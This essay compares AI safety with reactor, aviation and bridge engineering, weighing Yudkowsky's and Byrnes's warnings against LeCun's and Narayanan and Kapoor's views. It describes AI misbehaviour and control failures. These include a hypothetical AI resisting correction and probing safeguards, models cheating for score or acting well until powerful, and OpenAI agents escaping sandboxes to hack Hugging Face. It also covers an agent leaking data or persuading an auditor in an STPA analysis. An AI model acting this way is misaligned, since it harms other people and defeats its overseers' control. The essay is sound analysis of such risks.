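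Suppose that a generation of the other, prompt neutrons lasts a ten-thousandth of a second:

| k | Time for the power to double |
|---|---|
| 1.000 | never, the power is steady |
| 1.001 | about 45 seconds |
| 1.0075 | less than a tenth of a second |

A change of less than 1% in k separates a reactor that an operator can manage by hand from one whose power would grow about ten-thousandfold in a second if nothing slowed it.

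In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing a backup for the cooling system. The reactor's k rose when cooling water turned to steam, and its control rods had graphite tips that could briefly raise k further as the rods went in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded within seconds. Yudkowsky emphasises that Soviet engineers had a written theory, based on physics, of why this should not happen, and that AI companies have no such theory for their models.

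According to another reader of Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had worked out in classified reports how the reactor could explode. The manuals therefore forbade the conditions that led to the accident, but the control room did not display the quantity operators needed to watch, which had to be calculated by a computer in a separate building. If this account is right, Chernobyl also supports Leveson's view of accidents, since someone had identified the hazard and the operators lacked feedback about it.

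Similarly, a superhuman AI might act before its overseers understood what it was doing, because computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire. A small change might also be enough to let it break out of containment. Reactor designers have handled speed with automatic shutdown systems and designs in which rising heat lowers k. This worked because they knew what k was and the value at which it became dangerous. Adler points out that nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI.

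Kraus warns that the choice of comparison can determine the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which AI is harder to handle than nuclear weapons, for instance that the weapons don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed largely from fairly harmless chat assistants. Kraus wrote this in 2025, and the AI hacks of 2026 have made it harder to defend.

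### An intelligent opponent

In November 1988 a program written by the student Robert Morris spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. It got into some of them through a service that set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request and never checked the request's length. Morris's program sent 536 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote the address of the instruction that the computer would run next, which let the program take control. Honest users could have sent short requests for decades without discovering the flaw.

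An attacker can search for a flaw that rarely appears in ordinary use, just as a determined user can keep rewording a request until a filter misses it, so the flaw's rarity offers no protection. In an older dialogue by Yudkowsky, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert says that developers cannot add robustness against attackers at the end. The expert estimates that securing a novel system takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, and calls even that optimistic. It also means giving the system fewer features, because reviewers can check only so much code.

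Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superhuman AI could itself be the attacker. They expect training for success to produce systems that pursue goals, and they expect those goals to differ from the intended ones. Evolution, for example, favoured people who ate well enough to have children, but people ended up craving ice cream. An AI with unintended goals would have a reason to resist correction, and would search its developers' safeguards for flaws like the missing length check.

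But the AI becomes an opponent only if its goals have already gone wrong, and critics dispute that this is likely. Kraus observes that evolution, unlike AI training, had no engineer who could pause it, inspect the results and change the tests. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they first train on. A model can also fail without plotting, for instance by cheating on a task for a better score, and people could usually survive and correct such failures.

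Humanlike motives are a limited comfort, since humans sometimes seize power. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence would certainly understand what people value, but might not care. Still, the security comparison is weaker in one respect than the comparisons with space probes and nuclear reactors. Every probe is out of reach after launch and every reactor contains a chain reaction, but nobody has shown that every superhuman AI would be hostile. A cautious engineer might plan for a hostile one anyway, for the same reason that ASME requires safeties on elevators whose ropes will probably never break.

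### What engineers know before they trust a machine

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by asking what makes safety engineering work in the first place. Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, alongside colleagues who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly an answer to Achiam, who wants developers to write detailed specifications. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

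On Byrnes's account, engineers on such projects know what the device must do, such as deliver a measurement every few milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise. They also know the heat, vibration and radiation it will be exposed to. They understand its workings well enough to calculate its performance from the tolerances of its parts and to decide where it needs margins and redundancy. Their tests must then produce many measurements that match the calculations, because a mismatch can reveal something they have overlooked even when the device works. Engineers could not test the solar instrument inside the Sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked there the first time.

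Byrnes then imagines an AI whose owner wants it to build a hugely valuable company, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. An AI founder would likewise be valuable because it would do things its owner had not thought of, so the owner could not list its tasks in advance. Nobody could describe its environment either, because other AIs would be changing it at the same time. And nobody could calculate the AI's behaviour from the billions of numbers inside it.

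Byrnes still thinks developers need the engineers' methods. As with the solar instrument, there will be "no do-overs" the first time AIs have the chance to take power permanently, so they will have to behave well that first time. Byrnes calls the practices of high-reliability engineering the "bare minimum", which would make the task "very difficult" rather than "hopeless". Byrnes guesses that applying them would mean specifying and testing an AI's motives more than its individual actions, but does not know how that would work.

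Some readers who replied to Byrnes thought it was wrong to picture a single AI founder. One suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hack. Byrnes compared this to a plan for cars that covers only driving on a warm, dry indoor track at under ten kilometres an hour. A car that is almost perfectly reliable there can still be useless at speed in cold rain. This can happen with only one car, so the complexity of traffic doesn't explain the failure.

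Another reader, who had worked on large computer systems, pointed out that a developer would run a data centre full of copies. If 99.9% of them behaved well, people could build a reliable system from unreliable parts, as they build fairly reliable institutions from unreliable people. If three copies had to approve each dangerous action and each went wrong once in a thousand times, all three would go wrong together once in a billion times, provided that they failed independently, as aircraft control channels are meant to. Independence is a strong assumption here, because copies of one model share the same training and flaws. The idea is still an answer to the picture of a lone AI that nobody can check.

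### Testing ever larger bombs

Byrnes argues that the problem remains even if AI improves gradually, with each model only a little different from the last. The argument uses an example from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If the worry is about a bomb of a certain size, it doesn't help to test one a tenth as large and then one twice as large as that, because the testers can't learn from the smaller explosions where the threshold lies and will discover it only by crossing it. Byrnes therefore considers the speed of AI progress irrelevant to the argument, despite expecting that progress to be sudden.

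Calculation settled the matter in the 1940s. Small explosions can help if physicists have a theory that predicts temperatures and reaction rates, because they can check the theory before relying on it at full size. Byrnes gives tests the same role in engineering generally. Even a good theory can mislead. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. There is no comparable theory of AI motives for small tests to check.

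The example assumes a threshold with no warning signs below it, and critics doubt that AI has one. Kraus says the book gives no clear reason to expect a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs too strong to stop. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of quietly assuming a sharp threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page of their supplement. They guess that machine intelligence has thresholds, but say their argument doesn't depend on them, because weak and dangerous AIs would differ in many critical ways even if the change from one to the other were gradual.

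Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Anthropic researchers have described one such procedure, called Bumpers. Developers would look for signs of misalignment, return to an earlier stage of training if they found any, and repeat until they found none. They would also keep monitoring the model after release.

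A little probability helps to locate the disagreement. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of an unrecoverable failure at successive steps, given that the earlier ones went well, then the chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If AI development takes ten steps, each with a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through them all is about 90%. With two steps and a one-in-three risk at each, it is about 44%. A commenter who has run AI wargames used the second case to explain why several critical tries are worse than one. So gradual progress helps if each step teaches developers enough to keep the next risk very low, but hurts if it only adds chances for disaster.

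Optimists think AI itself will supply much of the learning. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers run at ten times human speed. In a month they would do more than 8,000 years of one person's work. They would start by aligning a system only slightly more capable than themselves, and that system could help align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a system that is both capable enough to be useful and safe enough to use.

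*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even an easy alignment problem could prove fatal, because a developer might lose control of its AI before fixing the remaining bugs, or skip the work to beat a competitor. The risk at each step therefore depends partly on how long companies are willing to pause.

### Safety engineering as a rebuke

Achiam accused people who worry about extinction of rejecting other fields' safety practices. That does not describe Yudkowsky and Soares well. In a page of their supplement, *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, they hold up American air traffic control as an example to AI companies. It handles more than 44,000 flights a day, with about one fatal accident per twenty million flight hours. They admire the reports that follow accidents, which can run to nearly two hundred pages. One traces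 a death to fan blade number 13 in the left engine, which cracked after 32,636 flight cycles. (Air traffic controllers have little to do with fan blades, so the credit for that belongs to accident investigators.)

They also cite NASA, which they say allows a crewed launch at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew, who are volunteers. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong with AI on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. That is between 27 and 68 times NASA's limit, and most of the people at risk have not volunteered. The physicist Arthur Compton set a stricter limit, deciding he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere came out above three in a million.

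These numbers are not strictly comparable. NASA's limit applies to one mission and is based on analysis of the vehicle, while Amodei's figure is a personal guess about a whole technology and includes disasters short of extinction. The criticism holds despite these differences, because a company whose head gave odds like Amodei's would not get permission to launch a rocket.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that nobody could build a superintelligence safely today, however rigorous the engineering. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to design a contagious virus that makes people immortal. The engineer would refuse, because those methods start from a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and no such design exists for the virus. On this view, the most important habit AI companies could copy from engineers is turning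 down projects they don't understand.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

Fast processes and narrow margins make the danger worse, but they aren't essential to the argument, because a slow mistake that nobody can reverse would be enough. The argument does require four other premises.

One premise is that somebody will build an AI able to take permanent control if it tried, before people understand such systems much better than they do now. Otherwise, failures remain recoverable, and engineers can correct them as they ordinarily do. Another premise is that the AI would have goals that give it a reason to try. This premise is doubtful if Amodei is right about humanlike motives, or if misaligned models mostly cheat and make mistakes.

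The argument also assumes that the attempt would succeed. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or cheap models that monitor stronger ones, could stop it. Adler partly accepts the proponents' reply that any such defence must itself work on the first try that matters. Viking 1's antenna illustrates the risk, although a defence with several layers can rely less on each one.

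The remaining premise is that the dangerous situation will differ from the tests in ways developers can't predict. This premise matters most to the comparison with bridges and aircraft. The same wargamer's comment suggests how it could be wrong. More realistic tests would give developers more relevant experience before the critical try, and monitoring and redundancy would make a failure on that try less damaging. These are standard safety engineering methods. The difficulty is that an AI, unlike a rocket, might be able to tell whether it is being tested. Byrnes also expects the dangerous systems to work differently from today's language models. If they do, experience with current models would carry over less well.

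People can have reason to worry without being confident in all four premises. Someone who gave each premise an independent 80% chance of being true would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. That figure is well short of the certainty in the book's title, but it is about 110 times the risk that NASA accepts for a crew.

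## The case that AI will become safe through use and ordinary regulation

Yann LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and was later chief AI scientist at Meta. People who share his view expect AI to become safe the way most machines did. Customers will use it, some systems will fail, engineers will fix what failed, and governments will write rules for each use as it becomes common.

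### Safe jets before there were jets

In 2023 LeCun compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, as TechSpot reported. Nobody could have answered, because the turbojet hadn't been invented yet. In another version, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he changes the date to 1920 and predicts that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and airplanes did.

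Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, which makes 1930 a slightly poor choice of date. But he did not run an engine until 1937, and in 1930 he could hardly have listed the ways a jet airliner might kill its passengers.

LeCun gave a fuller version of this argument in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, in answer to Yudkowsky. He imagines people in 1960 who build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand passengers in it without a test flight and hope it doesn't blow up. He thinks this would be stupid and that AI developers won't do anything like it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering too complicated to explain to the public, and he expects AI to become safe the same way. TIME's editors added a note that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

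The comparison depends on how far away superhuman AI is. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". If he is right, AI today is comparable to aviation in about 1930. If developers can build superhuman AI by improving the models they already sell, the better comparison is 1952, when the first jet airliner began carrying paying passengers.

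LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful AI can't suddenly appear. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, a Korean news report). The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, met the safety standards of its day, but metal fatigue still caused fatal crashes in 1954.

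### Rules for each use of AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will take time to have large effects, however fast its methods improve. Their argument does not require superhuman AI to be far off. Somebody still has to turn a new method into a product, and people and organisations have to change how they work before the product makes much difference. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened the first central power station, because their owners first had to rearrange buildings and jobs around it.

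Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of trials on real roads could be only somewhat bigger than the last.

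Narayanan and Kapoor think such delays leave regulators time to act sector by sector. In May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall. Cars offer a happier example. LeCun credits automatic emergency braking, which uses neural networks and is now compulsory in Europe, with cutting frontal collisions by 40%. (The study cited for that figure dates from 2015, before the European requirement, and covers rear-end crashes at low speed.)

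Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the current statement of this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI "transformative", expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity, so this is less of a retreat than it may seem. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now stress that institutions need serious reform to keep up. They also fault many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics for assuming that superintelligence would sweep all institutions aside.

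Alignment is only one of the defences they want. They call resilience, roughly the ability to limit harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today". It may not be neglected for long, as the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026).

The claim that adoption will be slow has held up less well. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no case of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, and they named the adoption rate as a key number to watch. By December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky were warning in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption was moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

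### What the Comet cost

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It flew much higher than propeller airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets while de Havilland made dozens of changes to deal with the most likely causes, such as an engine fire. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody knew what had gone wrong. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, and 21 more people died.

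Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, suspected metal fatigue, in which repeated loads crack a part that could easily bear any one of them. They put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate repeated flights. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it would split without exploding and destroying the evidence. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including about 1,230 that the aircraft had actually flown. The crack had started at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall. Salvage crews raised much of the Elba wreck from the seabed, and investigators found fatigue at another opening, in its roof.

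De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the accidents. A test cabin survived about 18,000 pressure cycles, fourteen times as many as the Elba aircraft. But engineers had earlier used the same cabin for a strength test at twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal around the openings and inadvertently made it more resistant to cracking than the cabins in passenger service.

The redesigned Comet 4 had a thicker skin and rounder openings. It began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before Boeing's 707, which later outsold it many times over.

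Other lessons in aviation were also expensive:

| What engineers and regulators learned | Accidents | Deaths | Time from the first of these accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure cycles can crack a jet's cabin | Elba and Naples, 1954 | 56 | nearly 5 years to the Comet 4's first service |
| Crews need warning of sudden wind changes near storms | New York 1975, New Orleans 1982, Dallas 1985 | about 400 | 13 years to a US rule requiring warning equipment |
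| A jammed valve can reverse a Boeing 737's rudder | Colorado Springs 1991, Pittsburgh 1994 | 157 | 8 years to the official finding, 11 to an order for a new design |

In 1959 US airlines had about 40 fatal accidents per million jet departures, although there were so few jets that a handful of crashes produced that figure. Ten years later the rate was below two, and by the 2010s it was around 0.1. Arnold Barnett, who studies airline safety at MIT, calculated that worldwide one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years.

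Air travel grew so much that deaths kept rising for years. Airline accidents killed more than 2,000 people in 1972, eighteen years after the Comet investigation. This history supports both LeCun's claim that refinement works and the TIME editors' note about the harm done along the way. It gives less support to the idea that nobody could have known better. Engineers had studied fatigue since railway axles began breaking in the nineteenth century, and de Havilland was looking for it.

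### When a failure teaches anything

Aviation could learn from crashes because each one did limited damage, investigators could usually find the cause, designs stayed the same long enough for the lesson to apply, and manufacturers bore the consequences of their mistakes. It is doubtful how far any of these conditions holds for AI in 2026.

A plane crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground. The worst airline accident, a collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583. Because the damage per accident was limited, fewer accidents eventually meant fewer deaths. AI failures have no such limit. If each year they became half as frequent but three times as damaging, the total damage would still grow by 50% a year.

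So far the known failures of AI agents have been limited. But David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for OpenAI's model launches before resigning in 2026, says trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale is growing (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a mistake by an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could be catastrophic, and they propose preventing any company from becoming that dominant. They also warn that if many products rely on one model, an attacker can use a single flaw in it against all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

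Investigators can already trace some AI failures to their causes. LeCun calls the 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "totally preventable". He says the sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, that OpenAI meant to keep the agents in were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, the lesson is as clear as the Comet's, and any developer can apply it. The sandbox design explains how the agents got out, but it explains less about why they attacked another company's systems once they could. LeCun says they were doing exactly what people had asked them to do.

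Gradual harms are much harder to trace than sudden failures. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people can usually tell when a vehicle has failed, while researchers still dispute what social media feeds do to their users. They expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others like social media. Leaded petrol shows how long a gradual harm can continue. It went on sale in 1923, did its damage slowly and mostly out of sight, and was sold for cars somewhere in the world until 2021.

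AI differs most from aviation in how quickly the product changes. Robinson oversaw the reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years, or about one every three and a half months, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The Comet investigators needed about six months to establish the cause, and the redesigned aircraft entered service four and a half years after the Naples crash, long enough for about 15 launches at OpenAI's pace. Airliners stay in production for decades with modest changes, and the sociologist John Downer attributes much of their reliability to that long service.

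Some lessons do carry over from one model to the next. A better sandbox will also contain the next model, unless that model is capable enough to find a new way out. A rule that an agent gets only the access it needs applies to any agent. Lessons about a model's behaviour are less likely to carry over, because its successor was trained differently. A regulator could require a hospital to keep one version of its software until someone had tested the replacement. This would restore some of aviation's stability, but the hospital would be using an older model. Hospital regulators also don't control what developers do with new models in their own data centres.

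Manufacturers also have to pay when their products do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and early airlines all competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost. They think the same mechanism applies to self-driving cars. Waymo, which they consider the most careful of four companies, leads on safety. Cruise lost its licence to operate in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and later shut down. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona. Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla, which they call aggressive, was still in business and facing lawsuits when they wrote.

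It is less clear that developers of general-purpose models bear the cost of their failures. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has called the Hugging Face hack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", but such a statement has little financial effect on a company unless a court or regulator acts on it. No company could pay for damage that exceeded the value of everything it owns. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a careless company going out of business would be little consolation if it had also destroyed civilisation.

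### If the first failure is the last

None of this is much comfort to people who fear that the first serious failure will kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Robinson now says that "the time for trial and error is over" and wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI's "Veteran of Twelve Reigns" Resigns in Protest*, a Chinese account of Robinson's essay, adds that in three and a half years at the company Robinson never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune.

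Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail early, while the stakes are low. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. An AI that behaved well only until it had power would not be caught this way. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AIs to look for signs of it.

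The filter also works only on systems that someone is deciding whether to deploy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks come mainly from deployment and much less from development. But Wallstreetcn reports that after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's safeguards failed again during a training run. A monitor raised the alarm but did not stop the model, and two and a half hours passed before a person ended the run. The slow pace at which institutions such as hospitals and banks adopt AI offered no protection, because the model was still in training.

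Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is resilience, which doesn't depend on predicting which system will fail. In aviation, for example, regulators require manufacturers to show that everyone can leave a full airliner within 90 seconds using half the exits. In January 2024 a Japan Airlines jet hit a coast guard aircraft while landing in Tokyo and burned out. All 379 people aboard the jet escaped, but five of the six on the coast guard aircraft died. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest early warning systems, better-protected infrastructure, mandatory reports of harm and protection for whistleblowers. To stop someone from making a biological weapon with an AI's help, they would control the purchase of dangerous materials, which works however the person learned the method.

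Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, says it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through such defences if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). An AI that could persuade a person to help might not need to defeat the technical barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The two sides therefore disagree about how persuasive AI will become, which researchers can partly measure.

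Someone who agrees with Bengio can still value resilience. It can make some disasters recoverable and slow others down, even if it can't help after human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor call most of their measures "no regret" policies, meaning that the measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. Their exceptions include releasing powerful models openly, which would give more defenders access but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would go ahead with these too, cautiously, and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

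## Can anyone specify what an AI system must do?

A regulator can hold a hospital's AI system to a standard only if someone has stated what the system must and must not do, and under which conditions. Engineers call such a statement a specification. In 2022 Achiam complained that almost nobody in AI alignment was urging the field to "sit down and actually write a damn specification", although Achiam thought nothing the field could do mattered more. Achiam pictured hundreds of pages giving specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

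Byrnes quotes this complaint in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* but disagrees with it. He argues that nobody can write a document specifying what an AI with roughly human abilities must do, and that the safety researchers who have started trying are wasting their time.

### Sensors, bridges and companies

A specification for a spacecraft's temperature sensor might require a reading every 10 milliseconds, with at most 0.1 degrees of noise and 0.5 degrees of drift a year, as long as the housing stays between −40 and 85 °C. One for a bridge might require the deck to sway no more than 30 centimetres when every lane is full and the wind is blowing at 100 km/h. (These numbers are illustrative.) Each requirement gives a quantity to measure, a tolerance and a set of conditions, so two engineers who have never met the designer can test the product and reach the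 same verdict.

Byrnes contrasts these with the imagined AI founder. It would judge success by a feel for the business that a person might need years to acquire, and it would make decisions too quickly for people to follow. Its owner could not write down the right decision beforehand and might not recognise it afterwards.

The owner could instead list only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes thinks this leads to a dilemma. If a smart AI obeys the letter of the list, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the list needs only one rule, "Don't do bad things." Either way, nobody yet knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys.

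Byrnes's argument about the letter of the list is convincing. Tax codes run to thousands of pages, and well-paid people still find gaps in them. The claim about the list's spirit is weaker, because people who want to do the right thing often disagree about what it is. A conscientious doctor may still need a rule on whether to tell a fifteen-year-old's parents about a prescription. A long document can't give a reader good intentions, but it can answer such questions for a reader who already has them.

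### The load nobody had stated

Even for a bridge, whose purpose everyone agrees on, a specification can leave out something important. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 with a main span of 853 metres, then the third longest in the world. Its deck was only 12 metres wide, and its stiffening girders were 2.4 metres deep, about 1/350 of the span. The designers had allowed for traffic and for the steady sideways push of a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed the bridge, but not for wind making the deck twist. On 7 November, in a wind of about 68 km/h, the deck began to twist, tilting by as much as 45 degrees. The main span fell into the water about an hour later.

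The designers had not considered that a steady wind can feed a deck's own movement. A simplified equation for the angle of twist, θ, is

I θ″ + (c − aU) θ′ + kθ = 0

where I is the deck's rotational inertia, k its stiffness, c the damping from friction, U the wind speed and a a number that depends on the deck's shape. In a light wind, friction takes out more energy than the wind puts in, and each twist is smaller than the last. Once U exceeds c/a, each twist is larger. If each were 5% larger, the twisting would grow tenfold in 47 twists, or in about four minutes at twelve twists a minute. The deck's breaking strength does not appear in the equation, so a larger safety margin would mainly have delayed the collapse.

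Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks the specification against what is needed in the real world. Federal investigators found that the Tacoma bridge could safely resist all the steady forces engineers usually considered, so it would have passed verification even though its specification was wrong.

Engineers had some warning of the danger. In 1854 a gale had twisted apart a suspension bridge at Wheeling, in what is now West Virginia, but later bridges were so heavy and stiff that designers had stopped worrying about such failures. The Tacoma deck had bounced since construction, and a professor at the University of Washington was testing remedies on a model when the bridge fell. Engineers tested the replacement in a wind tunnel and gave it stiffening trusses 10 metres deep.

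### Starting from the harm

One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that developers could specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states in which those outcomes become possible, instead of everything an AI does. For example, to prevent lightning from striking a machine, its designers should keep it indoors during thunderstorms. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson based on the view that safety is a problem of control, works this way.

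Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Analysts first name the losses, the harms that the people concerned won't accept, such as the company losing money it did not owe. They then name the hazards that could lead to each loss. One hazard is that the agent can send money to an account that nobody has confirmed as the supplier's. The analysts reverse this hazard to get the constraint that the agent must not pay unconfirmed accounts, and they can do so without describing good bookkeeping.

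Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what. A clerk approves any payment above $1,000, the agent sends instructions to a payment program, and the program sends instructions to the bank. Confirmations and statements come back the other way.

In the third step, the analysts take each instruction in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to consider, shown here for the instruction to send a payment:

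| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | The electricity bill goes unpaid and the power is cut off |
| The agent gives it when it should not | Money goes to an account number from a forged email |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the clerk has approved the invoice |
| The agent continues it for too long or stops too soon | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended |

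The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. The agent might pay the forged account because the email said the supplier had changed banks and the agent had no way to check. It might pay before approval by splitting a $4,500 invoice into five payments of $900, because the clerk was slow and no rule forbade it. Nothing has broken in either case. The analysts can put the remedies in the payment program, which the agent can't alter. The program could accept only accounts on a list that the clerk controls, and apply the $1,000 limit to each invoice's total.

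The split invoice is the kind of loophole Byrnes predicts. STPA gives analysts a reason to look for it before the agent starts work, and the remedy does not depend on the agent understanding the spirit of the rule. Somebody still has to think of the loophole, though. Analysts at Tacoma could have listed violent deck movement as a hazard, but only someone who knew what wind can do to a light deck could have traced it to a moderate wind.

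Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, derive rules that a computer can enforce from a similar example. Their agent resolves calendar clashes. When a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. They propose a separate program that blocks any email containing details private to someone else. A checking tool searched all sequences of steps up to a certain length in a mathematical model of the system. It found leaks without the rules and none with them.

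That guarantee applies to the model and assumes that the labels marking data as private are correct. Doshi and colleagues also chose a narrow agent because they think precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose one. In this, they concede a good part of Byrnes's argument.

### STPA inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a harder case, a hypothetical AI company that has an agent do research using the company's secret code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other AI models and a human auditor check the agent's work. Mylius took this arrangement from an existing sketch of a safety case. The paper lists six possible losses and follows one, the loss of intellectual property. It then concentrates on one of 18 hazards, that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, and looks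 for the causes of four unsafe actions.

Some of the causes are technical. A bug might stop a command from clearing the agent's memory, with no check to reveal the failure. Other causes involve people. The agent might persuade the auditor to approve something suspicious, or the security team might detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist. Testing the model alone would not reveal this last problem.

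Mylius found causes that the earlier sketch had not spelled out, though that sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. The study does not compare STPA with other systematic methods, and Mylius accepts that using those might have led to the same findings. It also didn't use details of a real company's system, so it can't show that acting on the results would prevent incidents.

The paper's best evidence on prevention comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that catching them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. They made this judgement in hindsight, but the effort was small enough for an AI company to repeat. When Mylius wrote, frontier developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way of finding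 hazards.

### Model specs and constitutions

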